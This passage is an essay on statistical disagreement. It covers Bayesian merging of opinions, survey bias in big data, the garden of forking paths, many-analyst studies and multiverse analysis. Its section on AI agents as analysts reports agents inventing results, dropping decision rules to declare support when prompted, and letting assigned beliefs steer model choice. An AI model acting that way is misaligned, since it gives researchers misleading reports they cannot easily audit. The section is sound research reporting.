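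The investigator can still use the pattern to decide what to do next. Asking whether the tablets or the staff changed after the 13th pair takes little effort. If the investigator finds no such change, they can treat more pairs and count the changes of winner again, having chosen that check in advance.

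## Whether enough data make opinions agree

Treating more pairs might also settle disagreements between readers. Many Bayesians accept that priors are personal but say this hardly matters in the long run, because enough data will bring everyone to the same conclusion. Lindley explained scientific agreement this way. The claim is true in some important cases, but it depends on conditions that large data sets often don't meet.

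### Two readers who come to agree

Suppose a sceptic expects vitamin C to win about 20% of pairs and an enthusiast expects it to win about 80%. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a *beta distribution*, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Let the sceptic's prior be Beta(2, 8) and the enthusiast's Beta(8, 2). After k wins in n pairs, the posterior mean of p is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

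so each prior counts for as much as ten imaginary pairs.

| Data | Sceptic's estimate of p | Enthusiast's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 13 wins in 17 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 130 wins in 170 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1,300 wins in 1,700 | 0.761 | 0.765 |

The gap between the estimates is 6/(n + 10), so ten times as much data makes it roughly ten times smaller. Agreement on finer questions takes longer, because both readers' estimates also become more precise. After 1,700 pairs, the sceptic puts the probability that p is above 0.763 at about 0.44, and the enthusiast puts it at about 0.58. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture, simulates a similar pair watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses their estimates are about 0.01 apart, but their probabilities for some events still differ by 0.23.

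### The merging theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Two people watch the same endless series of results and revise their probabilities by Bayes's theorem. They may disagree about how probable things are, but they must agree about what is possible, so that if one of them gives an event probability 0, the other does too. Write P and Q for their probabilities. Their disagreement after n results is

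dₙ = the largest value of |P(D | first n results) − Q(D | first n results)|

where D can be any event in the future of the series, including one that would take forever to observe, such as "the proportion of wins settles above 0.7". The theorem is that each person gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to 0. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this merging "in a strong sense", because it covers all future events at once and not just the next result.

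The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. If vitamin C keeps winning 13 pairs in 17, the ratio of the sceptic's probability to the enthusiast's settles at (4/13)⁶, so the enthusiast gave the results about 1,200 times the probability that the sceptic did. Once the ratio has settled, both people must give almost the same probability to whatever comes next.

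The theorem gives no limit on how long agreement may take. It also concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out, and a person can be certain of something that is false. QuantEcon notes that its own simulated coin falls outside the theorem, because both people gave probability 0 to the proportion of heads settling at exactly 0.65.

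Other results fill this gap for simple problems. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) considers a die with any fixed number of sides, and a group of Bayesians who all put some minimum probability on every reasonable region of the possible values. After enough throws, all their posteriors are concentrated near the observed proportions, whatever the sequence of results. This guarantee applies to the vitamin C trial if the coin-tossing model is right.

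### A probability of zero

Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by another number, so a hypothesis that starts at probability 0 stays there. Lindley therefore advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a tiny probability, since otherwise no number of astronauts bringing back samples of it could change his mind.

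After 1,300 wins in 1,700 pairs, the vitamin C reader whose even prior ran only from 0.4 to 0.6 would estimate p at 0.599, while a reader with an even prior from 0 to 1 would estimate 0.76. More pairs would only make the first reader more certain that p is just under 0.6. But if this reader had also given the wider prior a probability of one in a million, about 220 pairs with the same proportion of wins would have made the wider prior more probable than not.

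*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that opinions essentially cannot merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense unless this condition holds. But nobody can follow Cromwell's rule completely, because any choice of model gives probability 0 to everything outside it. The person who was certain of exchangeability broke the rule this way, so they learned nothing from the three long runs of 0s and 1s.

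### What the data cannot identify

People can also disagree forever without being dogmatic. Suppose a survey asks drivers whether they have driven while drunk in the past year, and 30% say yes. Nobody confesses falsely, but some of those who did it deny it. Then

reported rate = true rate × share of drunk drivers who admit it

If that share could be anything from 60% to 100%, the true rate could be anything from 30% to 50%. A larger sample measures the reported rate more precisely, but it cannot separate the true rate from that share. A true rate of 30% with complete honesty and a true rate of 50% with 60% honesty give the same probability to every possible set of answers. Statisticians call a quantity like this true rate *not identified*.

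Two analysts might both begin with an even prior for the true rate but differ in how far they trust the drivers. The trusting analyst gives a probability of 0.9 that more than 80% of the guilty admit it, and the other gives 0.1. (Each spreads the probability evenly within the ranges above and below 80%.) If more than 80% admit it, the true rate is below 37.5%. After a million answers, the trusting analyst puts the probability that the true rate is below 37.5% at about 0.87, and the other puts it at about 0.08. A billion more answers would not change these figures.

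This is consistent with the merging theorem, which guarantees agreement only about future observations. The two analysts do agree almost perfectly about how the next driver will answer. But the true rate is never observed, so to agree on it they would need another kind of evidence, such as roadside breath tests. An unrecorded confounder causes the same difficulty when analysts estimate the effect of a treatment.

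### Infinitely many unknowns

With a coin or a die, a prior that leaves nothing out will lead to the truth given enough data. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain how this can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In 1963 Freedman had constructed a prior for learning the probability of every whole number from 1 upwards. The true distribution was geometric with parameter ¼, which describes how many tosses it takes to get a first head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. The prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior concentrated on the geometric distribution with parameter ¾. This can happen because two distributions may match closely on all the common outcomes and still differ enormously on the rare ones, and when the possible outcomes are infinite, there are always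 rarer ones to come.

Bayesians answered that nobody would use such a prior, and Freedman had built it to fail. So Diaconis and Freedman studied a kind of prior that practising Bayesians had recommended for measurements. Each reading is the true value plus an error, and the analyst knows only that errors are equally likely in either direction. The prior spreads probability over the possible shapes of the error distribution, centred on the *Cauchy distribution*, a bell shape with very long tails. For some error distributions with three humps, the Bayesian estimate never converges. In large samples it is close to one wrong value about half the time, and otherwise close to another, equally far away on the other side of the truth. The ordinary mean or median would be close to the true value.

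A subjective Bayesian can reply with a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1948. Under this theorem, anyone who holds a prior can be certain in advance that their posterior will converge on the truth, because the cases in which it fails have probability 0 under that prior. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for a person who really holds the prior in every detail. But hardly anyone has detailed opinions about infinitely many unknowns, so analysts fill in the details for mathematical convenience. In problems with many unknowns, these details matter, and "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

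The Bayesian estimate in the measurement problem does converge if the errors have a single peak and become steadily rarer on both sides of it. Diaconis and Freedman recommend a "what if" test, in which the analyst invents data sets, works out the posterior for each and changes the prior if the results look absurd. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), they studied an outcome that may depend on any number of yes-or-no characteristics. Priors built from normal distributions always led to the truth, but flat priors, which some analysts choose in order to let the data decide, usually did not.

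### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The estimate in the measurement problem goes wrong because the flexible prior ends up behaving much as if the analyst had simply assumed Cauchy errors. The arithmetic is easier to follow under that simpler assumption. Suppose the true value is 0 and each reading is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. The Cauchy model gives a reading x a likelihood proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the unknown true value. For one reading of each kind the combined likelihood is

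- at θ = 0: 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25
- at θ = 1.73: 1/1.07 × 1/14.93 = 1/16

The wrong value 1.73 fits better than the truth, and −1.73 fits exactly as well as 1.73. After 50 readings of each kind, both wrong values fit about 5 billion times as well as the truth. If 52 of the 100 readings are +2 instead, 1.73 fits about 38,000 times as well as −1.73. The posterior therefore sits almost entirely near the wrong value whose side has more readings, and it jumps to the other when the majority changes.

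If analysts share the Cauchy assumption, their conclusions about θ will jump together, almost regardless of their priors. They will nearly always agree and nearly always be wrong, which is the danger Gelman and Shalizi identified when every available model is false.

A false model does not always do harm. An analyst who wrongly assumed normal errors would estimate θ by the average of the readings, which gets closer and closer to 0. An analyst who checked the Cauchy model with a simple plot would catch the mistake, because the readings form two clusters where the model predicts a single peak. Some false assumptions, however, leave no such sign in the data.

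### Very large data sets

In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, argued that huge data sets were making scientific theories unnecessary. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote in *End of Theory*. Rusbridge (2008), in *The End of Science?*, quotes the surrounding passage, in which Anderson dismissed "every theory of human behavior, from linguistics to sociology". His example was Google, which matched advertisements to web pages without knowing anything about either. The example suits his claim because a bad match does little harm and the company soon learns whether people click. Researchers who use a large data set to describe a whole population seldom get such quick corrections.

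Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how far such a description will be out. If n people out of a population of N answer a question, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers the whole population would give, and the square root shrinks as a larger share of the population responds. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between responding and the answer. It is 0 if people who would say yes and people who would say no are equally likely to respond. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer truthfully.

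Random sampling keeps ρ down to about 1/√N, but nothing does so when people choose for themselves whether to respond. Setting the error equal to that of a random sample of m people gives

m ≈ n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

Using a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation (ρ) of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting a preference, so Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report theirs. If 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, had responded in this way, their answers would have given an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 1/(99 × 0.000025), or about 400, people, even though most researchers would ignore a correlation that small. In a similar calculation for an evenly divided electorate, the usual confidence interval is so narrow that the true value lies about 76 standard errors from its centre.

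Size does eventually help. With the same ρ, answers from 99% of the voters would be about as informative as 4 million random ones. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), which discusses the vaccination surveys below, warns against assuming the same of data sets that are large but come nowhere near 99% of the population. ρ is also another quantity that the answers alone do not identify, because the sample contains only people who responded.

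COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to measure survey error. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys from early 2021 with the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Usual number of responses | Where the respondents came from | Error in mid-May 2021 |
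|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Addresses with a phone number or email on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses, with internet access supplied where needed | 4 points |

A random sample of 250,000 people would miss the truth by more than 0.2 percentage points only about one time in 20. An error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people, since the standard deviation σ is close to 0.5 here and (0.5/0.17)² is about 9. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimated that the Facebook survey in April was equivalent to fewer than ten random responses. Even if the CDC's count was wrong by 5%, the Facebook error was still between 14 and 20 points. The 95% intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official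 figure in 10 of 11 waves.

If the sceptic and the enthusiast had applied their priors to the vaccination rate and treated one week of Facebook responses as a random sample, their estimates would have differed by about 0.002 percentage points. Both estimates would have been about 17 percentage points too high.

Part of the error arose because the Facebook survey underrepresented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points and did not correct for education. Such corrections have limits, since the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method, and it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the time. Careful recruitment seems to explain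 most of the difference. A small sample was not enough to make a survey accurate, since two of three other smaller surveys also missed the official figure.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect trends and compare places, and a constant bias cancels out of a comparison. They tested how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. A random sample of nine people could not rank fifty states, and it would have taken nearly 4,000 to match the survey's ranking on 27 March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

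Bradley and colleagues object that the bias was not constant. It grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This is a serious problem for estimates of change, but it does not invalidate the ranking result. The responses gave as much information as fewer than ten random ones about the national rate, but as much as thousands about the ranking of the states. Both teams needed the CDC's count to work this out, and more responses from Facebook users could not have replaced it.

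## What happens when many analysts work on the same data

The two teams that argued about the Facebook survey judged it differently even though they had the same responses. One dispute is little evidence of how often analysts disagree in general, so over the past decade or so researchers have given dozens of analysts the same data set and question and compared their answers. These studies measure the kind of variation Yates feared when he worried that a customer could get any answer by consulting enough statisticians.

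### Thirty-two ways to analyse a small trial

A few choices can produce many analyses. Suppose the vitamin C investigator can record relief at 24 hours or at 48, keep or drop pairs in which someone took another medicine, and keep or drop pairs who had already been ill for three days. The investigator can also use only the direction of each difference or both its direction and size, and can test only for a benefit or for a difference either way. Five choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 analyses, and a referee might accept any of them. Ten such choices would give 1,024, and twenty more than a million.

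An investigator who tried all 32 and reported only the smallest p-value would be cheating, and most researchers know it. In American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), Gelman and his co-author Eric Loken worried more about an honest researcher who runs a single test. Write y for the data, φ for the choices about how to analyse them, and T for the test that results. They distinguish

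- T(y; φ), where the researcher fixes the choices in advance and would have run the same test on any data;
- T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but settles the choices after looking at the data, so that other data would have led to another test;
- outright fishing, where the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

The usual p-value calculation is correct only for a test fixed in advance, because a p-value depends on how the researcher would have analyzed different data. It also depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data.

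Imagine that vitamin C does nothing and the investigator treats 17 pairs of men and 17 pairs of women. The men's results are unremarkable, but vitamin C wins 13 of the 17 pairs of women. The investigator thinks of a good biological reason why women should benefit more, tests the women and reports a p-value of 0.049. If the men had shown the pattern, the investigator would have tested the men, for some equally good reason. The probability that at least one of the two groups gives a p-value below 0.05 is

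1 − (1 − 0.049)² = 0.096

which is nearly double the reported figure. The investigator ran only one test and never went hunting for significance.

Gelman and Loken call this the *garden of forking paths*, after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. One of their examples is Bem's first experiment on precognition, in which students did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem and two colleagues told critics that earlier experiments had led them to expect this result, and Gelman and Loken accept that account. But success with every kind of picture would also have counted as evidence of precognition. So would success with only the non-erotic ones, since one could argue that erotic pictures are distracting.

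A critic can imagine other ways the data might have been analyzed in almost any study, but nobody knows for certain what researchers would have done with data they never saw. A pair of papers from 2013 gives firmer evidence. Two groups of psychologists, working from similar theories, looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on how women vote and the other on whether they wear red or pink. They used similar methods and published in the same journal, but they counted different days as fertile and had different rules for excluding women. One group reported an effect on women in general, while the other reported opposite effects on single and married women. Both groups found statistically significant results in the comparisons they chose.

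Researchers can guard against this problem by testing a result on new data. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with the analysis fixed in advance. The second study had a 99% chance of reaching significance if their first estimate was right, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59).

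### Cournot's complaint

Statisticians knew about this problem long before they had the term "p-value". Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, finds it in French studies of the sex ratio at birth. In 1830 the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson concluded that the share of boys was really smaller among illegitimate births than among legitimate ones, and smaller in Paris than in the rest of France. Other statisticians kept dividing the births in new ways.

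Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, objected in 1843 that one could also sort births by season, by order in the family, or by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion. With enough groupings, at least one would show a striking difference by chance. A statistician who knew how many groupings had been tried could allow for them, but the failed attempts usually "leave no trace". For a reader who sees only the successful grouping, Cournot wrote, the probability "loses all objective substance". Mayo later made a similar point, that critics can audit an error rate only if researchers disclose what they did.

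Analysts can also disagree about how to allow for a search through many possible results. In 1922 the British civil servant William Beveridge reported cycles in rainfall and wheat prices. Gilbert Walker, a physicist who worked as a meteorologist in India, pointed out that Beveridge had picked the strongest of many cycles. For a single cycle chosen in advance, the probability that chance alone makes it at least h times as strong as expected is e⁻ʰ, which is 0.0067 for h = 5. Among 50 independent cycles, the probability that at least one is that strong is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)⁵⁰, or about 0.29. Beveridge accepted the principle but changed the assumptions in Walker's calculation so that his own conclusions survived.

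Shafer concludes that new terminology is unlikely to cure abuses that are older than the current terms. That seems right, though Cournot's complaint suggests one practical remedy, which is to disclose the unreported analyses. Projects with many analysts do this on a large scale.

### Referees and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

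The 61 analysts first worked separately. They then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own. Each team's answer was an *odds ratio*, the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin. The median answer was 1.31. Since red cards are rare, that is roughly five red cards in every 1,000 games for players with very dark skin, compared with four for players with very light skin.

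The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found significantly more red cards for darker-skinned players, nine found no significant relationship, and none found significantly fewer. The full range, which people often quote, exaggerates the disagreement, because 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the middle 15 lay between 1.21 and 1.39.

The teams differed more about how certain they were. Four of them reported the following:

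| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Mixed-model logistic regression | 1.31 | 1.10 to 1.56 | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

The first team's effect is too small to matter much, and the last team learned almost nothing. Counting only verdicts would hide this, because the first team would be recorded as finding an effect and the last as not finding one. Part of the difference arose because some teams allowed for repeated observations of the same players and referees, while others treated every observation as independent. One team that assumed independence got an interval from 1.20 to 1.21.

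Silberzahn and colleagues could not explain the spread in results by the analysts' expertise, their initial beliefs about referees, or their peers' ratings of their methods. But the teams used 21 different sets of *covariates*, the additional variables included in a model. One team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. The analysts argued over whether that adjustment made sense, because the data gave only the player's current club, while the red cards came from a whole career.

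### Brain scans and welfare states

Brain imaging offers many more choices, because an analyst has to clean and align the images before testing anything. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the field, 84% of teams answered yes to one question and about 6% answered yes to each of three others, so most teams agreed on those four. Between 22% and 37% answered yes to each of the remaining five. Teams sometimes gave different answers even when their maps of brain activity had been very similar at an earlier stage, so some of the disagreement arose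 when they turned a map into a yes or a no.

The largest attempt to explain such disagreements came from political sociology. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They supplied figures for immigration into 31 countries and an international survey with six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions, health care and jobs. Researchers didn't need a striking result to be published, because everyone who finished became a co-author.

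Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and for the change in that number, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

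Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences. They recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which kind of model to fit. These choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and attitudes explained 1.2% at most, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Of the variance between the teams' average results, 82% was unexplained.

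The data and code together determine each estimate, so in principle the teams' choices explain all the variation, and these figures are not evidence that the results were random. But the effect of one choice may depend on several others, and there were far too few teams to measure all the combinations. The calculation also had to leave out 59 choices that only one or two teams had made. Still, nobody could have predicted a team's result from a reasonably detailed list of what it did, which is a problem for a reader who has only the methods section of a paper.

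The verdicts also varied because researchers with similar results drew different conclusions from them. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Breznau and colleagues found no sign that the analysts' attitudes to immigration had affected their results, but a later reanalysis of the same project did. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes the reanalysis's findings for the 42 teams with a definite view. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report that it raised support for the welfare state, while teams that opposed it tended to report that it lowered support. The original claim that prior beliefs made no difference now looks too strong, although those beliefs still leave most of the variation in results unexplained.

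Perhaps the organizers of these projects chose unusually contentious questions. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports more encouraging results from 38 groups that analysed recordings of brain activity made by shining light through the skull. On one of the two data sets, at least 80% of the groups agreed about five of the seven hypotheses. However, agreement depended on the analysts' experience.

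The broadest check so far is *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts reanalysed one claim, and nearly 500 analysts took part in all. About a third of the reanalyses gave almost the same effect size as the original paper, and about three-quarters reached the same conclusion. Most of the rest found no clear effect, and very few found an effect in the opposite direction. A second analyst of an ordinary published claim will probably agree about the direction of the effect but may well disagree about its size.

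### Did the teams answer the same question?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl think the red-card project made analysts look less reliable than they are. In their view, the organizers never specified the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, so the teams estimated at least four different quantities.

If a team takes the question literally and only wants to know whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, it should adjust for nothing. But a team that wants to know whether referees discriminate has to compare players who are alike in other respects, so it should adjust for position, since defenders are more likely to be sent off. Other teams looked for whatever best predicted red cards. A few tried unorthodox methods because they knew many others were using the standard ones.

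Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about discrimination and listed every way of answering it that they considered reasonable. Age, height and weight could each be left out, have a straight-line effect or have a curved one. Position could be left out or divided into 5 or 12 categories. A model could include the club, the country or neither, and could include or omit the player's share of victories. That makes

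3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models

All 486 gave an odds ratio above 1, with a median of 1.28, and about two-thirds were statistically significant. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams' estimates.

This comparison exaggerates how much settling the research question reduces the spread. Without two extreme estimates, the teams' standard deviation falls from 0.45 to about 0.18. The 486 models also came from the same two researchers, who used one type of regression and one way of arranging the data, so their estimates vary less than those of independent teams would. A fairer comparison uses the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had asked about discrimination, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. Settling the question thus seems to remove the outliers and a little under half of the remaining spread. This estimate is rough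 because most teams never stated their research question clearly enough to be classified.

Agreeing on the estimand also did not make the answer correct. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded factor, such as the minutes a player spent on the field, would make the result non-significant if it had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards. They also found that darker players received fewer yellow cards, the referee's milder penalty. They concluded that better data would probably show no racial bias in red cards, even though the estimates from all 486 of their models were in the direction of bias.

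Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration project. Combining several measures of immigration with six kinds of social policy gives a family of hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits and have no effect on support for pensions, so two teams could report different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but answer that their project imitated a common situation in which social scientists have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

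If teams answered different questions, the spread of their results is a poor measure of how far experts disagree about any one question. But someone reading a single paper usually sees only one interpretation of a loose hypothesis and doesn't know that another team would have chosen a different one. For that reader, the spread gives a fair idea of how much to doubt the paper's main result. LMU Munich's *New Publication* describes a later paper in which Auspurg and Brüderl, who do not want to abandon many-analyst projects, recommend ways to get more out of them.

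### Running every reasonable analysis

The 486 models are an example of a *multiverse analysis*, in which the analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. A *specification curve* plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with their margins of error, and marks underneath which choices produced each one. A reader can then see whether the conclusion depends on a single decision. In the red-card data, for example, the estimates formed two clusters, near 1.2 and 1.3, and the lower estimates came mostly from models that adjusted for the player's club.

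The curve can also replace a single p-value. To test whether skin tone matters at all, an analyst could shuffle the skin-tone ratings among the players, rerun all 486 models, and repeat this many times. The shuffled data contain no real relationship, so they show how often chance alone would produce a curve as lopsided as the real one. This accounts for the forking paths that the analyst listed, because each shuffle includes all of them.

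Researchers used similar approaches long before these methods had names. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* mentions "extreme bounds analysis" in econometrics and combining many models in climate science.

Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. In the kidney-stone comparison, a multiverse analysis with two models, one adjusting for stone size and one not, would give opposite answers. Running both would not show that the unadjusted model is, on the usual account, a mistake. If ten more models also left out stone size, most of the models would favor the less invasive operation. The share of models that support a conclusion is therefore not the probability that it is true.

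*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports a complaint by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that most multiverses include alternatives without justification, and that careless ones can turn into analytic "black holes". One proposed remedy is to ask independent raters which options are interchangeable. This makes the list less dependent on one person's judgment, but the raters could still all make the same mistake. Analysts can also vary only the choices that somebody has noticed, and Breznau and colleagues remark that many choices are so small that researchers do not realize they are making them.

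### When the analysts are AI agents

Projects with human teams can take years. AI agents, programs built on language models that write and run their own code, can now do the same kind of analysis in minutes. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per analysis. With agents, a researcher can also change an analyst's beliefs while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible with people.

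Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses using four AI models and three data sets, including the one on red cards. They told every agent exactly what quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some for inventing results. In the remaining runs, the agents still disagreed, and on a question about television news and political opinions they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. So specifying the quantity to estimate does not eliminate disagreement among AI analysts either.

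The answers also depended on which model did the analysis and how the prompt described the task. The share of runs in which the hypothesis was judged supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, when the prompt openly encouraged a search for supporting results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

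An AI agent can give different answers when given the same instructions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) reports 480 attempts at one analysis of government appointments in Canada, with ten attempts for each combination of model, prompt and settings. Estimates sometimes differed within a combination, mostly because the agents prepared the data differently. Some of the spread among human teams may also be of this kind, but it would go unnoticed because teams aren't asked to repeat their analyses from scratch.

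Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each one 20 times. The agents used at least as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and their estimates were broadly similar. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for drawing a conclusion from its estimates, so a critic who checked only the calculations would have found little wrong.

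Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents an anti-immigration point of view, without telling them to reach any particular result. This changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues found that beliefs did change the average estimates. They gave each agent a short statement of belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average results of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The two experiments may disagree because their designs differed, since an agent that picks one model out of 100 has more room to favour a belief than one that reports everything it ran. The experiments also used different agents, and newer ones may behave differently again.

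The records of the agents' work show that the gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents decided what to try next. An anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent with nearly the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. A competent statistician could have responded either way. The agents' final choices widened the gap further. Even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes, agents with opposing beliefs reported opposing results.

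Reviewers seldom caught this. Across the four questions that Miao and colleagues studied, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts reviewed 40 reports, and for 31 of them at least two of the three experts found no major error, although the experts often disagreed with one another. Peer review can establish that an analysis is defensible, but a reviewer who sees only the final model, like Cournot's reader, can't tell what other analyses were tried.

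Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure what such a reviewer misses. Their *m-value* is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, and they estimate it by having agents run many analyses. If the human teams in the immigration project had picked their analyses at random from this collection, about 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. This suggests that some teams reported unusual analyses, but it could also mean that the agents' collection was too narrow. Balaji and colleagues note that the agents worked from examples that varied only seven kinds of choice, which the organizers had picked in advance.

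## Whether to keep the words "subjective" and "objective"

Most of the analyses in these projects were defensible, and calling one "objective" and another "subjective" would have done little to help a reader choose between them. Gelman and Hennig want statisticians to drop both words wherever they can. People use the words to praise and blame as well as to describe, and this affects how analysts behave. Analysts afraid of seeming subjective may hide a choice, or leave out useful information because using it takes judgement. Analysts proud of being subjective may present a prior as a personal belief and see no need to defend it.

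### Seven replacements

Gelman and Hennig replace "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. They replace "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context dependence, and they add stability, which they connect with both words. They call all seven "virtues". The vitamin C investigator could practise them like this:

| Virtue | What the investigator would do |
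|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish the protocol, the stopping plan and the data, and explain why relief at 24 hours matters more than relief at 48 |
| Consensus | Build on earlier trials, follow the usual methods where they suit the problem, and give reasons for departing from them |
| Impartiality | Keep staff from knowing who took vitamin C, take rival explanations seriously, and invite criticism |
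| Correspondence to observable reality | Define "better" by something staff can record, and say which future results would count against the claim |
| Awareness of multiple perspectives | Show what follows for a reader who expects a large benefit and for one who expects almost none |
| Awareness of context dependence | Say what the result is for, and admit any stake in the outcome |
| Stability | Repeat the analysis without the doubtful pairs, and repeat the trial with new patients |

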